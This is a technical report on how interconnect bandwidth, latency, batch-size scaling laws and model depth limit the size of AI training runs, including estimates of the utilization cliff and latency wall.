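| 4,096 | 64 × 8 × 8 | 178 ms | 45 ms | 32 ms | 85% |
| 32,768 | 512 × 8 × 8 | 22 ms | 6 ms | 32 ms | 41% |
| 32,768 | 128 × 32 × 8 | 22 ms | 15 ms | 8 ms | 74% |

If the developer only adds copies, the gradient exchange takes as long as before, but the chips finish their arithmetic in an eighth of the time. More tensor parallelism increases the total data sent but still saves time, because most of that data travels over NVLink. This requires at least 32 chips in one NVLink group. A larger batch would also help, as long as the model still learns efficiently from it.

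### Larger groups of tightly linked chips

32-way tensor parallelism over NVLink is a fairly new option. According to NVIDIA, NVLink connected groups of 8 GPUs in the H100's generation, at 900 GB/s per GPU, and has connected up to 72 since the next generation. NVIDIA originally listed 3,600 GB/s for Rubin but lowered the figure to 3,000 in September, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). From the H100 to Rubin, NVLink has become 3.3 times as fast, while 8-bit arithmetic has become 8.8 times as fast and the largest groups have become 9 times as large.

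Expert models benefit most from larger groups, because the whole all-to-all can stay inside one rack. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured the dispatch on GB300 racks, where NVLink is nine times as fast as the outside network. The dispatch took 475 microseconds among 4 GPUs and 638 among 64. Almost all of the increase comes from the share of tokens that have to leave their chip, which rises from 3/4 to 63/64. Spreading experts across a rack therefore adds little time beyond what it takes to move the extra data.

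The same holds for very small messages, at least in text generation. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports that the round trip for a single token per GPU stayed between 16.6 and 17.8 microseconds as the group grew from 8 to 64 GPUs. Another model, which sends each token to 16 experts, slowed down more because its tokens had to reach more chips.

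Developers need new software to take advantage of these groups. In nearly half of the configurations that Sul and colleagues tested, a simple baseline beat every specialized system, because those systems were designed for slower networks. Their own software overlaps transfers with computation and lets each GPU fetch the tokens it needs, so the GPU doesn't have to wait for a signal from every sender. The software raised training speed by 41% on 512 GPUs at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. In tests on single layers, the gains were largest when each GPU had few tokens, as happens in larger clusters.

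NVIDIA (2026) reports that training DeepSeek-V3 on Rubin kept more than 97% of its efficiency when the cluster grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. This is good evidence that the network works well at that size, but 1,024 GPUs fill only about 14 racks, and the largest sites have many hundreds of racks.

NVIDIA plans larger groups of 144, 576 and 1,152 GPUs, according to Sul and colleagues, and Google already links thousands of its own chips in one fast network. NVIDIA connects the GPUs in a Rubin rack with copper, which can carry such fast signals only a few metres. Optical links reach much further but have traditionally used more power. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack scale AI architecture* reports NVIDIA's claim that its newest Ethernet switches are five times as power-efficient because the optical parts are built into the same package as the switch chip. Those switches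 serve the slower network between racks. If optical links brought NVLink's speed to the whole building, the gradient exchange among 512 copies in the example would take about 5 milliseconds instead of 32.

Switches can also do some of the adding, which is called *in-network reduction*. Each chip sends its list to the switches, which add up the lists and return only the total. Each chip then receives about one number per list entry instead of two. For the 512 copies, this would cut the gradient exchange to 16 milliseconds and raise the highest possible utilization from 41% to 58%. It doesn't reduce pipeline or expert-dispatch traffic, because neither involves adding.

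## Batch size, model depth and latency as limits on parallel work

Training updates must happen one after another, and within each update, every layer needs the output of the layer before it. Faster links shorten the exchanges between chips but don't remove either of these serial chains, which is why Erdil and Schneider-Joseph see them as the main obstacle to very large training runs.

### The minimum time for a training run

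With unlimited chips, a run would still take at least the number of updates, times the number of operations in each update that must happen one after another, times the latency of each operation:

$$t_{\min} = \frac{D}{b} \times 4L \times t_L$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, $b$ the batch size in tokens, $L$ the number of blocks in the model and $t_L$ the latency of one step. The factor of 4 comes from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, in which each block has two matrix multiplications that run in order in the forward pass and in reverse order in the backward pass. The gradients for the weights add no sequential steps, since chips can calculate them later. Their model leaves out attention, which can run alongside the other multiplications in some designs and adds steps in others.

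Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give three sources of latency:

| Operation | Shortest time |
|---|---|
| One message between machines over InfiniBand | about 1 µs |
| All-reduce among 8 GPUs in one machine over NVLink | about 10 µs |
| Smallest matrix multiplication on an A100, with NVIDIA's standard software | about 4.5 µs |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that one multiplication and its communication take 9 microseconds. Newer software has already shortened the communication, with Shen and colleagues' all-reduce among four GPUs taking only 2.37 microseconds. The start-up time of the multiplication may now be the larger part, though better software could reduce that too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider 0.9 microseconds a generous lower bound for the total, because it is only a few times the delay of a single read from main memory.

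A model with 100 blocks would need at least $400 \times 9$ microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, per update. Training it on 15 trillion tokens with 4 million tokens per batch takes 3.75 million updates, so the minimum training time is just under four hours. With the 63 million tokens per batch that DeepSeek used, the minimum is 14 minutes. Real runs take months because each chip does far more arithmetic per step. A single matrix multiplication in the Falcon-180B run took about a millisecond, over 200 times the A100's minimum.

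Latency would matter much more if developers used enough chips to shrink that millisecond to a few microseconds. Adding chips can partly make up for limited bandwidth but not for latency. When latency is the bottleneck, data parallelism has an advantage because its copies of the model exchange data only once per update. But more copies require a larger batch, and a larger batch helps only if the model can learn from it.

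### Why larger batches stop helping

The gradient from a batch estimates how a change in the weights would affect the *loss*, a measure of prediction error, over all possible training text. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, so averaging over more tokens makes the update more useful. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more tokens hardly changes it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let $G$ be the true gradient, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the gradients from single examples, and $H$ the matrix that describes how the loss surface curves. Averaging over $B$ examples divides the covariance by $B$. If an update moves the weights by $\epsilon$ times the estimated gradient, the expected reduction in loss is approximately

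$$\epsilon |G|^2 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\left(G^T H G + \frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, which noise makes worse. With the best choice of $\epsilon$, the reduction becomes

$$\Delta L(B) = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^T H G}$$

$\Delta L_{\max}$ is the loss reduction from an update with no noise. $B_{\text{noise}}$, the *gradient noise scale*, is the noise in single examples relative to the strength of the true gradient. For batches much smaller than $B_{\text{noise}}$, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update. At $B = B_{\text{noise}}$, an update makes half the maximum progress, so a larger batch can at most double it.

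Over a whole run, this gives a trade-off between tokens and updates:

$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

A training run needs $D$ tokens and $S$ updates to reach a given loss, and $D_{\min}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the lowest possible values of each. The *critical batch size* is $B_{\text{crit}} = D_{\min}/S_{\min}$. A run at that batch size needs $2D_{\min}$ tokens and $2S_{\min}$ updates.

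If a model needs at least 1 trillion tokens and at least 250,000 updates to reach the target loss, its critical batch size is 4 million tokens.

| Batch size (tokens) | Tokens needed | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 1.125 trillion | 2,250,000 |
| 1 million | 1.25 trillion | 1,250,000 |
| 4 million | 2 trillion | 500,000 |
| 8 million | 3 trillion | 375,000 |
| 16 million | 5 trillion | 312,500 |
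| 32 million | 9 trillion | 281,250 |

Doubling the batch size from 0.5 million to 1 million tokens cuts the number of updates by 44% and requires 11% more training tokens in total. If the developer also doubles the number of chips, so that each update takes as long as before, the run takes 44% less time. Doubling the batch size from 16 million to 32 million tokens cuts the number of updates by only 10% and requires 80% more training tokens, so doubling the chips shortens the run by only 10%.

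McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modeling, Atari games and the strategy game Dota 2. The largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of images to millions of game steps, and the noise scale predicted it to within about an order of magnitude. The noise scale rose during training because the true gradient shrinks relative to the noise as a model improves.

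The formula for the noise scale is less reliable for language models. It assumes plain gradient descent, but language-model developers have mostly used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the update of each weight separately. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took checkpoints from two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, continued training from each with a range of batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that still matched the loss of smaller ones after 2 billion tokens. The noise scale underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude.

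In both models the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. Developers can therefore start with small batches and make them larger as training proceeds. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the smaller model, it reached a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates.

### How the critical batch size grows

A fixed critical batch size would be a serious problem for larger runs. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2022 that a developer gets the most from a given amount of computation with about 20 training tokens per parameter (the "Chinchilla" rule). Under this rule, parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of computation. A run with 1,000 times as much computation would therefore use about 32 times as many tokens and, at the same batch size, need about 32 times as many updates.

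In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argued that the critical batch size should grow with computation to the power 1/6. They reasoned that the less a model has left to learn, the more examples it takes to determine which change to the model is an improvement. The critical batch size should then be inversely proportional to the *reducible loss*, the part of the loss that a perfect model would eliminate. Under the Chinchilla rule, the reducible loss is roughly proportional to computation to the power -1/6. They treated their estimate as a conservative assumption and contrasted it with a law that DeepSeek had fitted to its own small runs, which has batch size growing with computation to the power 0.33.

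DeepSeek's law describes the *optimal* batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. The *critical* batch size is larger because it allows extra tokens in exchange for fewer updates. Both older laws use computation as the main variable, but later experiments found that the number of training tokens predicts batch size better.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The critical batch size hardly changed with model size when the number of training tokens, $D$, stayed the same. For a model with 302 million parameters, it followed $22.91 \times D^{0.47}$. They set the threshold at 20% more tokens than the minimum, so their values are lower than they would be under McCandlish and colleagues' definition, which uses 100%.

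In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found almost the same exponent with a different method. They trained hundreds of models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. They fitted a curve of loss against tokens for each batch size, used the curves to estimate how many tokens each batch size needs to reach the same loss, and fitted the trade-off formula to those estimates. The critical batch size grew with tokens to the power 0.46 in their smaller runs, and close to the square root when they included the larger ones. Two teams using different data, model designs and training schedules agree, which is better evidence than either of the older laws had.

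Bergsma and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers linked batch size to computation. When a series of models all follow the Chinchilla rule, tokens and computation rise together, so either appears to predict the batch size. Developers can separate the two only by varying the tokens per parameter.

The newest analysis of ordinary, non-expert models comes from Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*. He criticizes the trade-off formula because it implies that the most efficient batch is a single example, whereas real runs with AdamW do best with a larger batch. His alternative adds separate penalties for a small model, a small batch and too few updates:

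$$\text{Loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{M^\beta} + \frac{C}{K^\gamma}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $M$ is the batch size in tokens, $K$ is the number of updates, and the other symbols are constants. Schaipp fitted this law to a public collection of about 3,000 training runs and found that the optimal batch size grows as $D^{0.566}$. The law also reproduces Zhang and colleagues' finding that the critical batch size depends on the number of tokens and hardly on model size. But it predicts the loss itself less well. The fit sets the unavoidable part of the loss to zero, although nobody can predict text perfectly.

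The next table shows what each law implies for a run 1,000 times larger that follows the Chinchilla rule.

| Source | Batch | Grows as | Increase in batch size | Increase in updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | critical | computation$^{1/6}$ | 3.2× | 10× |
| DeepSeek | optimal | computation$^{0.33}$ | 9.6× | 3.3× |
| Zhang and colleagues | critical | tokens$^{0.47}$ | 5.1× | 6.2× |
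| Bergsma and colleagues | critical | about tokens$^{0.5}$ | 5.6× | 5.6× |
| Schaipp | optimal | tokens$^{0.57}$ | 7.1× | 4.5× |

The token-based measurements fall between the two older laws. In every case, larger training runs need more updates and so become more serial, but the number of updates rises much more slowly than it would with a fixed batch size.

The starting level matters as much as the exponent. For a training run of 15 trillion tokens, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a batch size of about 36 million tokens, and DeepSeek has used batches of 63 million. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 4 million in most of their calculations, which lowers the limits they derive on the size of training runs. However, the experiments behind the formula used far fewer than 15 trillion tokens.

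If the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens, a developer can raise it by training a smaller model on more text. Bergsma and colleagues found that when speed matters, such a model can reach the same loss sooner than a Chinchilla-style model, even though it needs more computation. This holds when training time depends on total computation divided by batch size. If latency were the limit, training time would depend mainly on the number of updates, and a large model trained on fewer tokens would finish first.

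### Newer optimizers and mixture-of-experts models

Most of these laws come from runs with AdamW. The newer optimizers Muon and SOAP treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling every weight separately. Muon evens out the update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. SOAP first rotates the gradient into nearly independent directions, then rescales each. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted that optimizers of this general kind would ever be practical for the largest runs, but noted that they could greatly increase critical batch sizes.

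*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW on models of up to 4 billion parameters and batches of 128,000 to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more tokens to reach the same loss, and its relative disadvantage did not shrink as batches grew. That makes Muon the better choice for large batches, but doesn't prove that its critical batch size is higher, since both optimizers could start to lose efficiency at the same batch size. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) examined critical batch size in a 320-million-parameter model and found that Muon's was comparable to or larger than AdamW's.

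NVIDIA has since tested much larger batches. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 3 trillion tokens. With Muon, the model averaged 62.2% on coding tests at 25 million tokens per batch, 63.7% at 50 million and 61.9% at 75 million. Tripling the batch thus cut the number of updates by two-thirds and lowered the score by only 0.3 percentage points. In other tests, Muon and SOAP remained stable at up to 100 million tokens per batch, while AdamW got worse as batches grew.

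A second model, with 72 billion parameters, reached a lower final loss with Muon at 50 million tokens per batch than with AdamW at 25 million. But only the Muon run started with small batches and enlarged them during training, so some of the gain may come from this schedule. The runs were also small, at about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or a hundred-thousandth of the likely size of the largest runs of late 2026.

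Muon and SOAP add some communication. AdamW can update any part of a matrix separately, but Muon and SOAP need the whole matrix, and both tensor parallelism and the usual way of dividing the optimizer's work split matrices across chips. Khona and colleagues assign each chip complete layers to update and send out the new weights during the next forward pass.

Mixture-of-experts models might also tolerate larger batches, because each expert's small share of the tokens makes its gradients noisier. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, measured the effect in 1,800 runs with Muon, on models with 10 to 324 million parameters in use per token and up to 6 billion in total. The optimal batch size followed

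$$B = 6.48 \times D^{0.518} \times A^{-0.084}$$

where $A$ is the share of experts in use. The exponent for tokens is again close to one-half. The exponent for sparsity is so small that using 1 expert in 64 raises the optimal batch by only 42% compared with an ordinary model. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation, sparsity permits larger efficient runs only if the batch grows faster than the square root of the sparsity, which would mean more than eightfold here. Khona and colleagues' account suggests why the effect is weak: attention and other shared layers still process every token, so they have to cope with the full batch. Tian and colleagues measured the optimal size, however, and the critical size might respond more strongly.

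### Depth and shallower models

The second serial chain gets longer when developers add layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how deep a model of a given size should be, so they inferred a rule from the models in the Chinchilla study:

$$L \approx 3.67 \times \left(\frac{N}{10^6}\right)^{0.27}$$

The rule gives about 24 layers for a model with 1 billion parameters and 120 for one with 400 billion. Most of the growth goes into wider layers, which chips can process in parallel. But the rule describes what one group of developers chose to build, which may not have been the best choice.

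Other sources suggest different exponents. According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), developers commonly scale depth and width in proportion, though existing theory can't establish that this makes the best use of computation. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, depth would then grow with parameters to the power 1/3. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 152 combinations of depth and width in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* and found an exponent of 0.46. For a model with 1,000 times as many parameters, the earlier exponent implies 6.5 times as many layers, and these two imply 10 and 24 times as many. Sun and colleagues' models had at most 50 million parameters, so their result is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

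Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue for shallower models. They trained 30 models with 17 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that width should grow with computation to the power 0.34, and depth to the power 0.12. At the largest size, a model with 64 layers had a loss 0.12 higher than one with 32 layers, although the shallower model had 8% more parameters. Their depth exponent is close to the 0.135 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule implies under the Chinchilla rule. But their two exponents together imply that parameters should grow with computation to the power 0.8, far above Chinchilla's 0.5, which is a reason to treat the exponents with caution.

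If shallower models learn as well as deeper ones, they allow considerably more parallelism. Halving the number of layers halves the serial operations in each update. If the number of parameters stays the same, the layers also become about 1.4 times as wide, which eases the memory bandwidth limit.

For a Chinchilla-style run 1,000 times larger, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's depth rule gives 2.5 times as many layers, and Bergsma and colleagues' square-root law gives 5.6 times as many updates. Multiplied together, these increases raise the minimum training time about 14-fold, so the 14 minutes in the earlier example would become a little over three hours.

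## How large a training run could get before these limits bind

If a training run must finish in three months, a larger model leaves less time for each update, because it needs more training tokens and therefore more updates. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive two limits from this constraint. Beyond the *utilization cliff*, at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, chips lose much of their speed because they spend too long moving data. Beyond the *latency wall*, at about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in time.

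### The latency wall

With 100 blocks and 9 microseconds per step, as in the earlier example, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion such updates. At 4 million tokens each, they would process 8.8 quadrillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount for a model with about 440 trillion parameters, and the size of the run is

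$$6 \times (4.4 \times 10^{14}) \times (8.8 \times 10^{15}) \approx 2 \times 10^{31} \text{ FLOP}$$

In general, the largest model that a developer can train in time $t_{\text{train}}$ has

$$N_{\max} = \frac{b \times t_{\text{train}}}{80 \times L \times t_L}$$

parameters, where $b$ is the batch size in tokens, $L$ the number of blocks and $t_L$ the latency of one step. The 80 is the product of 20 tokens per parameter and 4 steps per block. Since tokens rise in proportion to parameters, the size of the run is $120 \times N_{\max}^2$.

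### The utilization cliff

At the latency wall, chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. Keeping them busy makes each update take longer, partly because the pipeline has to stay full. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assign each block its own pipeline stage, so a zero-bubble schedule needs about $2L$ groups of tokens. For each group, a chip performs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. An update therefore takes as long as $12L$ multiplications in a row, compared with $4L$ at the latency wall.

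Each multiplication also has to be large enough that memory and the network can keep up. Because the links between nodes are the slowest part of the system, the calculation treats a node of eight H100s as if it were one large chip. Memory bandwidth requires groups of 591 tokens, as derived earlier. The network determines how large a piece of the weight matrix each node needs. If the piece is a square with side $d$ and the group has $n$ tokens, the six multiplications take $6d^2n$ MAC, and the node receives about $8dn$ numbers in four all-reduces. Arithmetic and communication take equally long when

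$$\frac{6d^2n}{C} = \frac{8dn}{B}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{4C}{3B}$$

Here $C$ is the node's arithmetic speed, $3.96 \times 10^{15}$ MAC per second, and $B$ is the rate at which it can receive 16-bit numbers, $2 \times 10^{11}$ per second. That makes $d$ about 26,400. Multiplying a 26,400 × 26,400 piece by the numbers for 591 tokens takes the node 104 microseconds, so an update at full speed takes $12 \times 100 \times 104$ microseconds, or 125 milliseconds.

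A three-month run has time for only 63 million updates of that length. They would process 250 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model with 13 trillion parameters. The run would use about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP and occupy 2.4 million H100s at their full rated speed. The next table compares this case with two others. All three use batches of 4 million tokens and models with 100 blocks.

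| What sets the pace | Shortest update | Largest model | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth, with chips at full speed | 125 ms | 13 trillion parameters | $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP |
| Latency, with a full pipeline | 10.8 ms | 150 trillion | $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP |
| Latency, with chips mostly idle | 3.6 ms | 440 trillion | $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP |

The middle row applies when bandwidth is plentiful, as in NVIDIA's SuperPOD configuration, whose links between nodes are 4.5 times as fast as InfiniBand. Using the SuperPOD figure for a whole run is optimistic, because it means assuming that every node in the cluster has the faster links.

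To check these formulas, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a simulator. For a run of a given size, it tries every way of dividing the work and finds the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They place the cliff where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. A run at that threshold is still possible, but each operation takes 25% more chip time than on a single GPU. For ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, the cliff is at $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for the V100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2017, $3 \times 10^{28}$ for its successor, the A100, and $2 \times 10^{28}$ for the H100. The H100 has a lower cliff than the slower A100 because its arithmetic speed increased more than its memory and network bandwidth did.

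### What happens beyond the cliff

Efficiency falls more gradually than the word "cliff" suggests. When bandwidth is the bottleneck and the model and batch size stay the same, the earlier traffic calculations imply that utilization falls roughly as the number of chips to the power -1/4, or about -1/3 once every block has its own pipeline stage. Ten times as many chips would then make the run 5.6 times as fast in the first case and 4.6 times as fast in the second. When latency is the bottleneck, utilization is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so adding chips doesn't make the run faster.

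A larger run usually trains a larger model, whose bigger matrices slow the decline in utilization. If batch size and depth stay fixed, the formulas above imply that utilization falls only as the fourth root of the size of the run. A run of about $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, 16 times the size at which utilization starts to fall, would have half the utilization and need 32 times as many chips. That would be expensive, but a developer with enough money and electricity could do it. Latency replaces bandwidth as the main limit at around $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, where utilization would already be below a third of its normal level.

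### Why batch size and depth matter so much

Both ceilings are proportional to the square of batch size divided by depth:

$$\text{largest run} \propto \left(\frac{b}{L}\right)^2$$

Halving the number of blocks therefore quadruples both ceilings. The ceilings also scale with the square of the training time, so cutting it from three months to one lowers them ninefold, which matters for AI systems that retrain themselves quickly. Because of these squared terms, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their results are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

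The assumed batch of 4 million tokens dates from GPT-3. With everything else unchanged, both ceilings rise with the square of the batch size, so the 63 million tokens that DeepSeek has used would make them about 250 times higher. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens, 275 times the original assumption, would make them about 75,000 times higher and move the latency wall from $2 \times 10^{31}$ to nearly $2 \times 10^{36}$ FLOP.

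Keeping depth at 100 blocks makes these numbers optimistic, because larger models are usually deeper. The baseline effectively assumes a constant ratio of batch size to depth, at 40,000 tokens per block. In the simulator, batch size grows as computation to the power 1/6 and depth grows nearly as fast, so the ratio changes little.

If the batch grows faster than the depth, the ceilings rise by more than the simple square suggests, because a larger run permits a larger batch, which permits a still larger run. Suppose the ratio grows as computation to the power $\alpha$, starting from a reference run of $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The distance from that run to each ceiling, counted in orders of magnitude, is then multiplied by

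$$\frac{1}{1 - 2\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the latency wall is about 8 orders of magnitude above the reference run. With $\alpha = 0.2$, roughly the value implied by DeepSeek's batch-size law, it is about 13 orders of magnitude above it, at $3 \times 10^{36}$ FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, so parallelism would not be a practical limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$, there is no latency wall.

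The utilization cliff moves just as much. In the simulator, DeepSeek's law raises it from $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that result rather optimistic. Epoch AI found that the law from Zhang and colleagues, whose measurements were published only days before the original analysis, puts the cliff at about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. Later experiments have supported a similar law, so this figure is a better estimate for H100 nodes than the headline $2 \times 10^{28}$.

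### How a run beyond the original cliff became feasible

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded that a training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP was technically feasible, even with the chips spread over many sites. This is 2.5 times the size at which Epoch AI had earlier expected utilization to start falling. The main difference is the batch size, which the 2025 article put at 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating Bergsma and colleagues' square-root law to a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens.

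The effect is easiest to see in the time available for each update. The run lasts 100 days:

| Batch size | Updates | Time available per update |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 500 million | 17 ms |
| 1.1 billion tokens | 1.8 million | 4.8 s |

With 100 blocks on H100 nodes, a full-speed update takes at least 125 milliseconds, and latency alone sets a minimum of 3.6 milliseconds. The run would therefore be possible with the small batch, but very inefficient. The large batch allows almost 40 times as long as a full-speed update requires, which leaves room for a much deeper model.

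The batch size of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated far beyond the experiments behind it, but the conclusion does not require a batch that large. A batch of about 32 million tokens would leave 138 milliseconds for each update, just over the full-speed minimum, and DeepSeek has already trained with batches twice that size. Epoch AI's analysis is weaker on coordinating chips within each site, which it treats as a solved problem. It assumes 30% utilization, in line with past runs, instead of deriving the figure from a model of the network.

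### Tokens per parameter

Another difference from the original analysis works against Epoch AI's run. The model has 72 trillion parameters but uses only 4 trillion for each token, so it trains on 500 tokens per active parameter instead of 20. Developers often train small models on extra data because smaller models cost less to run after training.

This lowers both ceilings. Batch size, depth and latency determine how many tokens a developer can process in three months. If $D_{\max}$ is that number and $k$ is the number of tokens per active parameter, the largest run is

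$$6 \times \frac{D_{\max}}{k} \times D_{\max} = \frac{6 D_{\max}^2}{k}$$

Going from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter lowers the ceilings 25-fold. With the original batch of 4 million tokens, the cliff would then be below $10^{27}$ FLOP, around the size of the largest known runs. The larger batch more than offsets this, and together the two changes raise the ceilings about 3,000-fold.

Developers could instead train a larger model on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI considers this an implausible way to get past the latency wall, because the Chinchilla results imply that the model would learn less from the same computation.

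### Mixture-of-experts models and larger groups of chips

In the simulator, the H100's cliff for mixture-of-experts models is at $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, 3.5 times higher than for ordinary models. This result depends on two guesses by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph: that developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, counting those a given token doesn't use, and that the batch can grow with the square root of sparsity. The first guess lowers the ceilings, as extra training data does. A model that uses one-eighth of its parameters would train on 160 tokens per active parameter, which cuts the ceilings eightfold. The second guess offsets this. If it is wrong, as Tian and colleagues' measurements suggest, mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage.

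Nodes of eight chips are also out of date. For a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, the same closed-form method puts the cliff at $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, even with batches of only 4 million tokens. The rack does about 36 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as a node of eight H100s, and its outside links carry about 40 times as much data. Its smallest efficient multiplication is slightly smaller than the node's and takes under 3 microseconds, compared with 104 for the node. That is less than the assumed latency of 9 microseconds, so latency now sets the cliff.

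The full simulation would probably give a lower number. For H100s with NVLink-speed connections throughout the cluster, the closed-form method also gives $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, but the simulation gives $4 \times 10^{29}$. Still, larger groups of tightly linked chips have probably raised the cliff at least tenfold since 2024. Finishing a run of $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP in three months would take over 80 million Rubin GPUs at full 16-bit speed, so few developers will be able to test the estimate soon.

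Other assumptions make the ceilings too high. The simulator leaves out chip failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect to be difficult but manageable in clusters of a million GPUs or more. It also assumes that chips communicate at constant speed, that every expert receives the same number of tokens, and that attention adds no steps or memory traffic.

### What faster hardware could change

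Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several improvements to the H100 and recorded where utilization falls below their 80% threshold:

| Hardware | Ordinary models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| H100 as sold | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | $7 \times 10^{28}$ |
| All latencies ten times shorter | $1 \times 10^{29}$ | $7 \times 10^{28}$ |
| NVLink speed throughout the cluster | $4 \times 10^{29}$ | $7 \times 10^{29}$ |
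| Both improvements | $5 \times 10^{31}$ | $1 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and ten times shorter latencies | $9 \times 10^{31}$ | $6 \times 10^{32}$ |

For ordinary models, shorter latencies alone raise the cliff 5-fold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold, because removing one bottleneck helps only until the next one takes effect. Going from NVLink speed to unlimited bandwidth less than doubles the cliff for these models (last row).

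Bandwidth is easier to improve than latency. According to Epoch AI, latency improved more slowly between 2017 and 2024 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Reducing latency tenfold, to the 0.9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat as a lower bound, would also raise the latency wall a hundredfold, to about $2 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP. They call making both improvements perhaps unrealistically optimistic, and they expect better interconnects to raise the cliff by at most a factor of 100.

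Developers would run short of money well before reaching these limits. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of $10^{30}$ FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### Comparison with power, chips and data

In its 2024 study of how far training could scale by 2030, Epoch AI compared the latency wall with three other limits:

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | What the range assumes |
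|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one run, across several US sites |
| Chips | $1 \times 10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
| Data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, with no AI-generated text |
| Latency | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $1 \times 10^{32}$ | batches that start at 60 million tokens and grow with the model |

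Taking all four limits together, Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be possible by 2030. Latency would not constrain runs until they were at least 15 times larger than that.

Epoch AI's latency range is close to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's wall, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Epoch AI assumes batches 15 times larger and runs of up to nine months, both of which should put the wall far higher. However, it also assumes much longer delays and far deeper models, with several hundred layers. With NVIDIA's standard software, the delay of an all-reduce between nodes grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, reaching 50 microseconds per multiplication, including start-up time, in a cluster of 300 million H100s. Epoch AI counts eight multiplications per layer because it includes attention, so each layer takes 400 microseconds per update,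 compared with 36 in the simpler model.

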